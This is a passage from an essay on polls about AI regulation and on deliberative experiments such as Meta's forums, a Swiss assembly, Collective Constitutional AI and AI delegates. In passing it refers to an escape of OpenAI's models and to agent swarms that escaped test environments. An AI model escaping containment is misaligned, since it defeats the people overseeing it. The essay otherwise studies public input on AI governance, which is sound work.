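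Support for particular safeguards is higher still. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority*, found that 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than people until they have shown that they can control it. Support for the off switch was similar among Democrats (88%) and Republicans (83%). The parties differ much more on how serious they think the risks are. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. Many Republicans evidently support safeguards even though they don't consider the risks very serious.

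Agree-or-disagree questions tend to inflate support, because some people agree with any reasonable-sounding statement, and few would defend AI that nobody can switch off. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute also used a better method, making voters choose between policies. Mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative, and having no regulation lost every time.

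Annenberg's figures also show that people who are less worried about AI often still want it regulated. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to be bad for the country and 9% expected it to be good. Among heavy users, 29% expected it to be bad and 29% expected it to be good. Yet 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, not far below the 71% of non-users who thought so.

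The public is less sure about who should make the rules. Only 1% of Annenberg's respondents were unsure whether the government had done too little, but 33% were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. In the Fox News poll, 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, and in the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the heads of AI companies. Advocates of citizens' assemblies could see this as an opportunity, though people who distrust both politicians and executives may not trust an assembly either.

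### One public, two majorities

Public support for a pause in AI development can depend heavily on the answers a poll offers. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause in the development of advanced AI until someone proves it safe. A year later, Quinnipiac asked what American AI companies should do and offered four options. Only 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down.

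Both results could come from the same people without anyone changing their mind. If 100 adults answered as Quinnipiac's respondents did, 30 would want to stop, 47 would want to slow down, and 23 would want neither or not know. If they were then asked only whether they support a pause, with no option to slow down, the first 30 would say yes. If 34 of the 47 also said yes, because a pause is closer to what they want than carrying on, the total would be 64.

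This is only a possible explanation. The polls were a year apart, and a pause "until proven safe" is a longer commitment than one until somebody has evaluated the risk. The institute also campaigns for a ban. To isolate the effect of wording, a pollster would have to split one sample at random and give each half a different wording.

Campaigners can still fairly cite this example as evidence that most Americans would accept a pause if the alternative were to continue at full speed, but not that a pause is most people's first choice. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which describes a poll from the same month as Quinnipiac's, also concludes that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Amodei's proposal to pace AI without halting it is closer to this preference than the Statement on Superintelligence is.

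People's views on the pace of AI also don't show where they want it to lead. Someone who says AI is moving too fast may want superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030, or may want better medical software and no superintelligence at all. The 57% who welcome AI in medical research and the 82% who would hold back smarter-than-human AI until someone can control it suggest that many people want useful tools now and superintelligence later, if at all. But those figures come from separate surveys. To learn how many people want that combination, researchers would have to offer the same people both futures in one survey and state what each would forgo.

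### Whether people give the same answer twice

Opinions that people make up on the spot are a poor guide to policy. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse examined surveys in which the same people answered the same policy questions every two years. Many respondents changed sides with no apparent pattern. He concluded that they had no real opinion and had answered out of politeness.

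The Annenberg Public Policy Center ran a similar test on AI. It surveyed 1,241 people in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. A correlation of 1 between the two sets of answers would mean that people kept exactly the same positions relative to one another, and 0 would mean that their first answers did not help predict their second. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country, almost the same as the 0.66 for how often people used AI, which is something they should know about themselves. So most respondents were probably not answering at random. But the 0.64 covers only 1,089 people, apparently because the others were unsure at least once, and those are the people most likely to have no settled view.

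Answers to a narrower question were less stable. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% in the four months between the surveys, and the correlation was only 0.55. Over the same period, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, a change within the margin of error. People may have learned something about electricity bills between the surveys, so the 12-point shift need not mean that they answered carelessly in the spring. But a governor who had approved a data centre in March because only half the public objected would have faced a clear majority against it by July.

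Attitudes have also changed over longer periods. In Pew's surveys, Americans who were concerned about AI outnumbered those who were excited by about two to one in 2021 and now do so by more than five to one, though Pew changed its wording slightly. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly 40% of Americans told Gallup in 2026 that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, after two years in which attitudes had improved. Americans have good reason to keep revising their views, since the technology has changed so much. Their general unease seems firm enough for a legislator to rely on, but their opinions on particular measures may change before a law can be passed.

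### A choice between safety and innovation

Most polls let people ask for safety without giving up anything else, but Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made respondents choose between safety and other goals. The survey company Dynata questioned 14,239 adults for the study in December 2025, with at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States.

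In this method, a conjoint experiment, people choose between packages of features instead of rating each feature separately. Each package was a proposal for regulating AI and had three features: its purpose (strengthening people's safety or technological innovation), who wrote it (government authorities or technology firms) and where it applied (nationally or internationally). One respondent might have to choose between national safety rules written by the government and international rules written by companies to promote innovation.

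Each person considered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, in random order. For each setting, they read a short, balanced account of AI's benefits and risks, then compared three pairs of proposals. Each person made nine choices, giving about 128,000 in all. Because the computer combined the proposals' features at random, the researchers could work out how much each feature added to a proposal's chance of being chosen.

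Safety mattered most. Proposals with that purpose were 12 percentage points more likely to win than those meant to promote innovation, winning about 56% of the time against 44%. These figures slightly understate the preference, because some pairs had the same purpose. Three features with two options each make eight possible proposals, and the computer never paired a proposal with an identical one, so three of the seven it could be paired with had the same purpose. When both proposals were for safety, one won and one lost, a win rate of 50%. Safety must therefore have won about 60% of the pairs in which the purposes differed (3/7 × 50% + 4/7 × 60% ≈ 56%).

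A 60 to 40 split would be a comfortable victory in an election, but it is well short of the 82% or 86% in the AI Policy Institute's agree-or-disagree questions. People rated even the less popular options above the middle of a seven-point scale, so many of those who chose safety would also like innovation.

The other preferences were about a quarter as strong. People chose government authorities over companies in only about 53% of the pairs that compared the two, and chose international rules over national ones about as often. In the workplace, they had no clear preference between government and companies. They favoured international rules most for warfare, where one country's weapons threaten another.

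The countries differed in ways that matter for Landemore and Tang's hope of coordinating the United States and China. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too weak to be statistically significant in China. People in China preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, while people in the other five countries preferred international rules. Support for international rules was therefore weakest in the two countries whose governments would have to cooperate. The experiment did not cover superintelligence or a shared slowdown, and people might feel differently about those.

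In these results, people who saw AI as riskier, less predictable or more likely to affect them put more weight on safety in their policy preferences, whereas left–right ideology made no difference. The researchers compare this with nuclear power, where opinion has shifted after accidents. If they are right, another incident like the escape of OpenAI's models could change what people want more than any campaign could, and a long period without incidents might weaken support for safety rules.

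Lundgren and Tallberg acknowledge that they reduced regulation to three features and measured opinion only once. Their respondents came from online panels with quotas for age, gender and education, not from the random samples Roser insists on. That could bias estimates of support in a country, but is less of a problem for comparisons between features, since the same people judged all of them.

### Few voters put AI first

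Public worries and preferences about AI have little effect on politicians if people vote on other issues. Every month Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" They answer in their own words and may name more than one problem. In July 2026 Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone (Gallup, 2026).

Gallup's *Most Important Problem* reports that in September, 30% of Americans named the government or poor leadership as the country's most important problem, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration. Only 1% gave an answer that Gallup filed under "advancement of computers/technology", the nearest category to AI, and the figure had not been higher in any month since March. People in other countries also put other problems first. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) describes a Gallup survey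 of 107 countries in which the economy was the top answer almost everywhere.

Nearly three-quarters of Americans are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but about one in a hundred calls AI the country's biggest problem. These findings are compatible, since people tend to name what is hurting them now. Some who fear for their jobs because of AI may also have said "unemployment", which Gallup counts separately. Gallup also began its September survey on the 1st, before Jacob Coxon's warning and Amodei's essay.

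A low rank is also weaker evidence of indifference than it seems. Abortion and the environment each got 1% in the same month, and gun control got less than half a percent, though all three are politically important. A small group that cares intensely can influence a party more than a large majority that cares a little. But the Gallup figures do show that a senator could oppose the safety standards that 86% want without necessarily losing many votes.

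AP-NORC's figures show how important people consider different aims of AI policy, rather than how AI policy compares with other issues. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Most respondents might still consider the price of food more important than AI policy as a whole.

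### What people would give up

Quinnipiac came closest to asking what people would give up for safety. It asked whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% said yes. But 77% of respondents in the same poll wanted companies to slow down or stop anyway, so most of those who said yes did not see a slowdown as a drawback.

The other 23%, who had not asked for a slowdown, are more informative. Even if everyone who wanted to slow down or stop supported the standards, nine of the 86 points of support must have come from this group. So at least 39% of them (9 out of 23) would accept a slowdown for the sake of safety. This is evidence that some people are willing to give something up, but the poll did not tell them how long the delay would be or what they would miss.

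A Fox News poll in December 2025 offered voters a more definite trade-off. 80% of registered voters preferred a careful approach that manages AI's risks, and 20% preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). This seriously weakens Trump's claim to speak for the public on the AI race. But voters could choose caution while assuming that the United States would stay ahead anyway. Fewer might choose it if they were told that China would build the most powerful AI first.

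People often object to the effects of fast AI development when they can see them near home, as the 61% who oppose local data centres do. The harm from slow development, such as the preventable deaths Andreessen writes about, is harder to notice. The 57% who expect AI to help medical research presumably do not want to lose that help. A pollster could divide a sample into three groups and tell one that safety standards would not delay new medicines, another that they would delay them by one year, and the third by five years. If support for the standards stayed near 86% in every group, it would be very firm. If it fell to 45% in the one-year group, the present majority would depend on the standards causing no such delay.

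### Experts and other elites

Who makes decisions about AI would matter less if experts and the public wanted the same things. Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared the views of American adults with those of about 1,000 people who work on AI, all surveyed in 2024. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But 58% of the public and 56% of the experts worried more about the government regulating AI too little than too much.

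The experts may be optimistic because they know more, because optimism serves their interests, or because people who dislike a technology rarely make a career of it. The employees' letter of July 2026 suggests that many of them have grown more alarmed since 2024. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that, in their seven countries, people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job put less weight on safety than others did, and more on government control. Most ministers, judges and senior journalists belong to that group. The difference was only a matter of degree, but it gives the rest of the public some reason to doubt that elites will weigh the risks as other people would.

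### Outside the United States

Most of the detailed surveys are American, and the United States is not typical. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covered 32 countries, found that the number of people who said AI made them excited nearly equalled the number who said it made them nervous, and often the same people said both. Asians and Latin Americans were more likely to be excited, and Europeans and North Americans were more likely to be nervous. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that people in Southeast Asia were consistently the most optimistic about AI and also trusted their own governments most to regulate it.

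Aguirre's claim about humanity rests on an American poll and may therefore not hold elsewhere. A global consultation of the kind Landemore proposes could well be more favourable to AI than an American one. But people can be enthusiastic about AI and still want it regulated. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, support for regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States, although Chinese respondents cared least about putting safety ahead of innovation.

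The evidence is weakest for the places where most people live. China and India have more than a third of the world's population, and the seven-country experiment surveyed about 2,000 people in each. The only African country it included was South Africa, which has roughly 4% of the continent's people. All the respondents came from online panels, which tend to miss villagers, older people and anyone without a good internet connection. Chinese respondents may also hesitate to tell a survey company that they don't trust the authorities, which makes their preference for government regulation hard to interpret. GovAI, a research centre in Oxford, reviewed earlier surveys in *What does the public think about AI?* and likewise cautioned against generalising the findings to other parts of the world.

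### What would settle the point

Pollsters could test whether opinion on banning superintelligence is firm enough to act on by surveying large random samples in the United States, China, India and several African countries, including people who are offline. Some respondents would be offered a slowdown as an alternative, and some would be told of a drawback to the ban, such as five years' delay in new medicines or a Chinese lead in AI. Six months later, the pollsters would ask everyone again. If most people in each country chose the ban both times, however the question was put, the campaigners would be right that the public has already answered. If majorities chose it only when no drawback was mentioned or no slowdown was offered, legislators would know that people want caution, but not how much they want after hearing the case against it.

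## What has happened when citizens deliberated about AI

Landemore and Tang's case for assemblies depends on people who deliberate about AI reaching conclusions that an opinion poll would have missed, and on somebody with power then acting on those conclusions. If deliberation changes people's views very little, campaigners for a ban can rely on the polls. People who would leave the key decisions to elected governments can fairly ask what a new process adds if the organisers ignore its results.

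Technology companies have commissioned most of the experiments so far. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) reviews those by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Governments and universities have also held a few.

### Meta's Community Forums

Meta has run the longest series of public forums on AI, with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The lab's director, James Fishkin, invented the deliberative poll, and its associate director, Alice Siu, argues that the public should govern AI. The lab helps design the forums and writes the reports on them, so it is judging its own work.

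The first big forum, in December 2022, was about harassment in virtual reality. Survey firms recruited social media users, who discussed the issue over a weekend, questioned experts and rated 56 proposals. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll®*, support for letting platforms see video from members-only spaces rose from 59% to 71%. Harsher measures remained less popular. Only 43% wanted to remove spaces with repeated bullying, up from 39%.

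Meta counts 6,488 participants. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) counts 7,863, because it includes everyone the software assigned to a discussion room, even those who never finished the surveys. The 7,863 participants spent an average of 2.4 of the five scheduled hours in the rooms. The forum showed that deliberation on this scale is feasible, but it was much briefer than a citizens' assembly.

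Meta then turned to AI. The table shows what it asked in each forum, and which changes it has linked to the answers.

| Forum | Participants | Question | Changes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullying in virtual reality, December 2022 | 6,488 in 32 countries | How far should platform owners act against bullying? | A tool that detects speech automatically and helps to mute it |
| Chatbots, October 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | What principles should guide how generative AI deals with users? | Notifications to users, an approach to chatbots' memory, a more neutral default for AI agents |
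| AI agents, October 2024 | 887 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | How should agents interact with people and tailor their help? | None named |
| AI agents, November 2025, with five other companies | 503 in India and the US | How should people use agents, and where are they most valuable? | None named |
| AI glasses, November 2025 | 319 in the US | What may the glasses record, and who decides? | None named |

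Meta writes that the 2022 forum "played a direct role" in the muting tool. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* says more vaguely that the results "informed" strategy and "guided" features, which an outsider can hardly check. Meta also cites an overwhelming consensus that chatbots should use people's past conversations as long as users know about it. That finding suits a company that wants to personalise its products, and Meta might have done the same without a forum.

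After the 2024 forum, Meta promised to disclose more about how it used the results, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. But Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* and *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* list what participants preferred without naming a decision that changed. Meta says, reasonably, that results can take time to have an effect, but it has now had two years to act on the 2024 forum. The Behavioural Insights Team found that most participants in Meta's earliest pilots wanted the company to use the method again, provided that it acted on their recommendations.

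### How much people changed their minds

The 2023 forum is a good test because it had a control group. YouGov interviewed about 16,000 people from its online panels, found 5,476 who were interested in taking part, and invited most of them. The rest only answered the surveys. If participants' support for a proposal rose by 0.8 points on a ten-point scale and the control group's rose by 0.3, the forum's estimated effect would be the difference, 0.5 points.

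By this measure, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) found that deliberation had statistically significant effects on 4 of the 38 proposals in the United States, 7 in Brazil, 8 in Germany and 11 in Spain. At the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about two in each country (5% of 38). So deliberation clearly changed some opinions in Spain, but the American total is only slightly above what chance would produce.

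The changes that did occur make sense, because American participants had learned to distinguish between two proposals that can sound alike to someone answering quickly. Compared with the control group, they became less willing to let a chatbot use past conversations without telling the user (by 0.6 points) and more willing to allow it if the user knew and could delete them (by 0.5).

Chang and colleagues add, correctly, that an opinion that survives counter-arguments is also a considered opinion. If Americans think much the same about most chatbot rules after a weekend's discussion as before, a company could learn nearly as much from an ordinary survey for far less money. But it wouldn't know that without running the forum at least once.

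In the 2025 forum on AI glasses, deliberation seems to have helped the undecided most. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that opposition to glasses that decide for themselves when to record rose from 55% to 73%. The share with no opinion fell by about nine points, the share in the middle by about six, and support by only about two. These are net figures, so more individuals may have switched sides. An early poll would have identified the majority correctly but underestimated its size.

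Participants learned more about terminology than about how the technology works. The share who could correctly describe frontier AI rose from 51% to 79%, but the share who knew how AI models learn rose only from 40% to 47%, and just 13% could say afterwards what kind of data language models use. Such a group can decide whether strangers should be allowed to film them with smart glasses, but it would have more trouble judging a company's evidence that its next model is safe, and would have to rely on experts, as Lippmann expected.

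### Why the starting point and the agenda matter

Participants in Meta's AI forums also came to think better of AI. In the 2023 forum, the share of American participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose from 50% to 54%. In 2025 it rose from 38% to 47%, which was still lower than where the 2023 group had started. The two groups were different people, but two years of news and experience had apparently lowered opinions more than a forum raised them. A government that held an assembly in 2023 could not assume that citizens would reach the same conclusions in 2026.

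Meta sells AI, so it has an obvious interest in a process that makes people like AI more. But not every result favoured the company. Support for having no rules on the use of AI glasses in public fell from 36% to 24%. An advisory committee also vetted the briefing papers, which presented both sides. Academics with nothing to sell have seen a similar effect. In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen and colleagues (2024) asked randomly recruited Norwegians to discuss uses of AI such as parole decisions and the placement of refugees. The participants became more supportive of those uses, and the study included a comparison group that had discussed another subject.

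People often seem to warm to AI when they examine particular uses of it, but that doesn't show they would warm to superintelligence. Someone can like a program that helps place refugees and still oppose a machine that nobody can control, so whoever sets a forum's agenda has a lot of influence over whether participants end up enthusiastic or alarmed.

### Citizens who chose their own subjects

In November 2025 the AI Center at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, let the members of a citizens' assembly on AI set much of the agenda. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who answered a survey, 177 were free for four days and willing to attend. These volunteers were better educated than the other respondents, and the weighted lottery that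 picked 40 of them partly corrected for this.

The 40 met over two weekends. They heard from experts and two members of parliament, narrowed eight groups of issues down to five, and wrote 20 proposals. They wanted a federal office for AI, a tax on providers whose AI permanently destroys jobs, a label for work made by people, and an independent body to check that companies behave ethically. On average, the 39 members who answered an exit survey said they had become more favourable to AI. No control group answered the same questions, so it is hard to tell how much of this change the assembly caused.

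Members rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11. But the assembly met at EPFL, an EPFL professor gave the introductory lecture, and one proposal calls for lasting public funding for AI research at institutions such as EPFL. The members may well have been right to want this, since Swiss people trust universities with AI far more than they trust technology companies. A sceptic would still prefer a host that did not stand to gain from such funding.

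The assembly could not require anyone to consider its proposals, which the EPFL AI Center calls a working basis for academic, institutional and political reflection. No Swiss authority had promised to respond to them, so a minister could reject the job-loss tax without giving a reason.

Belgium's government convened a panel in early 2024, when it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. According to the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Citizen's panel on AI issues*, 60 randomly selected citizens discussed the future of AI in the EU and agreed on nine key messages. Davies (2024), in *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI*, notes that they met for three weekends and that no earlier presidency had organised a citizens' assembly. Few ministers would dispute their main message, that AI should serve everybody's interests and leave no one behind. The panel also came late, since Belgium had just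 concluded the negotiations on the EU's AI Act, as Missions Publiques mentions in introducing the panel's report. The panel could still influence how governments applied the Act, but it had little chance of changing the text.

### How 1,000 Americans wrote rules for a chatbot

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. The participants were chosen to resemble the population in traits such as age and income. They used Polis, a website on which people vote for or against short statements and can add their own. Because they could not reply to one another, this was a consultation rather than a deliberation. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

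The researchers kept the statements with broad support across the different groups of voters, removed duplicates, and reworded the remaining statements as instructions. For example, a statement that AI should not say racist things became an instruction to choose the less racist response. A model then compared pairs of responses, picked the one that better followed an instruction, and learned from those choices. Anthropic usually trained its models the same way, but with instructions written by its staff.

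About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. The public put more weight on objectivity and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each document. The two models did equally well in language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, which include age and disability. The two models' political leanings were similar. These results answer one practical objection to public input, that it would make the model worse.

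The experiment had only a small effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added a principle on disability rights from the experiment to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, again written by a small internal team. The Collective Intelligence Project has moved on to testing models. It reports in *Democracy and AI* that its evaluations influenced model tuning, safety decisions and release planning in 2025, but this is its own account.

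The experiment also shows how much power the editors of a consultation have. Somebody had to decide which statements were duplicates and how to word the instructions. When the Finnish innovation fund Sitra held a similar online discussion about AI in public services, citizens proposed more than 560 statements and only 171 were accepted. The others may have been rejected for good reasons, such as repetition or abuse. If a company does the editing, outsiders need to see what it rejected.

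### OpenAI's grants

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten teams $100,000 each to develop democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave, and said the results would not bind it. One team asked 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond to difficult requests, such as one for advice about abortion (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, 2024). Participants described the values behind their answers and judged which were wiser. About 89% felt the process had represented them well. Another team worked on summaries that give each sizeable group its share of the statements, so that a fifth of the participants could fill one place in a list of five. This would partly address the fear that summaries leave out minorities, though a view held by only 2% would still need a list of 50 to get a place.

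OpenAI set up a small team in 2024 to build on this work. In August 2025 it reported that it had asked over 1,000 people around the world to judge chatbot answers. It then compared their judgements with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some of the parts they disagreed with. This is one of the clearer cases of a company changing a rule because of public input. But OpenAI chose which disagreements to act on, and the rules covered only what a chatbot may say, so they placed no limits on what OpenAI may build.

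### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares argued to an audience at Harvard that superintelligence would kill everyone. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, answered objections from the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of identical surveys before and after the event.

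Participants estimated how likely it is that AI will cause human extinction, or something similarly bad, if companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that overstates the change, because people chose from ranges up to 20 points wide and the median moved up by one range. Most people (54) kept the same estimate, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

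Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The experts may have already heard Soares's best arguments, or they may have found Kestin's objections stronger than newcomers did, but two people are too few to tell.

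These figures are weak evidence about the public, because the audience chose to attend. People who thought the book's title absurd had little reason to come, so the surveys can't show how they would have responded to the same arguments. The audience began with a median estimate of 50%, whereas the median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5%. Only about half of the 180 people present answered both surveys, and those Soares bored or annoyed may have been less likely to answer the second.

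A random sample would remove the first problem, but not all the others. There was no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may give the answer he wants. The speaker and the moderator also wrote the study, and they acknowledge most of these limits. The event shows that an hour of argument can make some interested people more worried, but a talk by an equally able optimist might have had the opposite effect.

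### AI interviewers

Kestin and Soares reached 89 people, while Anthropic's AI interviewer reached nearly 81,000 Claude users in a week in 2025. No team of human researchers could hold so many conversations so quickly. Unlike a normal survey, an AI interviewer can also ask follow-up questions. If a nurse says she hopes AI will save her time, it can ask what she would do with that time.

But as in any mass consultation, people gave their first answers, though in unusual detail. Anthropic also controlled every stage. It made the product, recruited its users, wrote the questions, and used its own model to ask them.

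The AI interviewer may also be biased, like the unusually secular or individualist models in The Economist's comparison. Suppose a devout grandmother in Lagos tells such a model that her family should decide how she uses AI. It might ask what she herself wants, which is a natural question in California, and then classify her reply as personal choice. If the model repeated this error in thousands of interviews, the results could make Nigerians look more like Californians than they are.

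### AI delegates

In November 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago gave each person an AI agent to deliberate on their behalf (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*). Each agent first interviewed the person it represented about a policy question. The agents then met under false names, so that nobody's status counted, and each sent one message per round. After every round another AI drafted a policy, and the agents argued about the draft.

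The researchers first tested this on simulated people, for whom a language model had written life stories typical of Americans. In 1,000 trial discussions, the simulated people had to write rules for swarms of AI agents, like those that have escaped from test environments. They agreed at the first opportunity every time, which would be remarkable among real people and suggests that they were too polite to represent anyone with a serious objection.

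The researchers therefore ran nearly 6,000 further discussions in which the agents had to divide a budget among four priorities, so that more for one meant less for another. The researchers measured influence by how closely the final budget matched what each invented person had wanted. If someone wanted a 40/30/20/10 split and the group settled on 25 for each priority, the gaps are 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half their sum is 20, so the match is 80 out of 100.

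An agent had more influence if its owner told it to write longer messages, be less cooperative or ask for specific numbers. Honest numbers worked better than exaggerated ones, and speaking later also helped. Agents that ran on Claude had more influence than the others, and those that ran on Mistral had less. Sanders complained that confident, high-status people dominate discussions. With agents, the advantage would pass to people who know how to instruct one or can afford a better one.

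Finally, 746 Americans tried three methods in random order. In one they joined a discussion themselves, in another their agent spoke for them, and in the third a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part themselves, 6.9 for the agent and 6.1 for the single AI. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part, based on a questionnaire after each method. When people compared the three methods directly, agents closed about 58% of the gap (an advantage of 0.33 over the single AI, against 0.57 for taking part).

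Even the people who took part in person were talking to four AI agents that played invented characters, so the study did not compare AI delegates with human deliberation. Participants split evenly on which of the two they would prefer. A single model, Google's Gemini, played every agent in this part of the study and wrote every policy. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier research which found that agents with assigned political positions drift towards the model's own views as a debate goes on. Eighty percent of participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

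### Whether a simulated citizen is a citizen

The invented people in these experiments have nothing at stake. They can't lose their jobs, vote out a government or complain that the summary misrepresented them. A model generates their opinions by estimating what people like them would think, so an assembly of them could at most predict what citizens might say and could not consent on their behalf.

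An agent that has interviewed a real person has a better claim to speak for that person. But deliberation is also supposed to change the people who take part. In the study, participants who had sent an agent changed their own budgets by an average of 14 percentage points between the start and the end. Some of that may be carelessness, but where they had really changed their minds, their agents had been arguing for budgets they no longer wanted. An agent that checked with its owner before the final vote would reduce this problem.

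The best argument for AI delegates is that they could examine confidential information. A company can't show its security weaknesses to 1,000 citizens, but it could show them to 1,000 agents and delete the agents' memories afterwards. That might let the public influence decisions that now depend entirely on inside information. But citizens would have to trust a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it, and the company might own the model that reached it. Evaluators embedded in the company could inspect the same information, and the public can at least question an evaluator. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it.

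### What nobody asked

None of the companies asked participants whether it should build superintelligence or how fast it should develop AI. Meta asked about chatbots, agents and glasses, Anthropic about a chatbot's rules and people's hopes for AI, and OpenAI about how its models should answer. Gelauff and colleagues list 54 deliberations held on Stanford's online platform up to December 2025, each with at least 100 participants. AI is a listed topic for eleven of them. Superintelligence and the pace of development are not listed for any, though a broad label such as "AI policies" might cover either.

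Participants in Meta's 2024 forum considered whether an AI agent should remember their conversations, yet Meta describes the forum as useful with "personal superintelligence on the horizon". France's public consultation before its February 2025 AI summit, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), likewise took for granted that companies would build AI and asked only how to make good use of it.

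The companies have a reasonable excuse for not asking forums how fast to develop AI. A company can change what its chatbot remembers, but it can't set the pace of AI development worldwide, and participants might resent a question whose answer nobody could carry out. That excuse doesn't apply to decisions a company makes alone, such as how much of its research to hand over to AI. The question of how fast to develop AI also easily meets Meta's conditions for a forum subject, which are that it is significant, poses difficult trade-offs and affects more than a single product.

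The Swiss assembly came closest to the question without prompting. Its members wrote that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics" and wanted to limit AI's power to make decisions by itself. In the survey beforehand, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. But none of the 20 proposals would slow AI down. The members may have thought that a country without a leading AI company had little say over AI's pace, or they may have cared more about jobs and fraud. The Harvard survey covered extinction, but not what anyone should do about it beyond making it a priority.

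### What would settle the point

An independent body could put the missing question to about 1,000 people drawn by lot in each of several countries, asking, for example, whether the law should let companies use AI to design its successors. Supporters and opponents would each write half the briefing papers. To test how much the agenda matters, the organisers could have half the groups start with the benefits of AI and half with the dangers. A control group would answer the same questions without deliberating, and everyone would answer again six months later.

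If most participants still wanted a ban or a slowdown after hearing the best case against it, regardless of which side they heard first, the campaigners could say that considered opinion supported them, as the polls did. If the answer depended on which side participants heard first, neither the polls nor the assembly would be a reliable guide.

To test whether anyone acts on the result of a deliberation, a company or government would have to say beforehand which decision was open and how it would respond to each possible answer. So far the clearest results of public input have been a muting tool, a principle on disability rights and some changes to the rules for a chatbot. If a company delayed a profitable model because a citizens' assembly asked it to, that would be much stronger evidence that deliberation can influence a key decision.

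## How internal discussions at AI companies reach the public, and how early

All the main positions depend on how soon people outside the companies learn of key decisions. Advocates of journalism need reporters to learn of a decision while it is still open. People who would leave such decisions to elected governments need ministers to know by then, and the organisers of a citizens' assembly need to know months earlier. Even Sacks, who dismissed the warnings, asked for evidence that only insiders could supply.

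Outsiders learn about AI companies mainly from employees who talk anonymously or resign in public, from documents that courts and regulators demand, from the companies' own reports, and from outside evaluators.

### Anonymous sources

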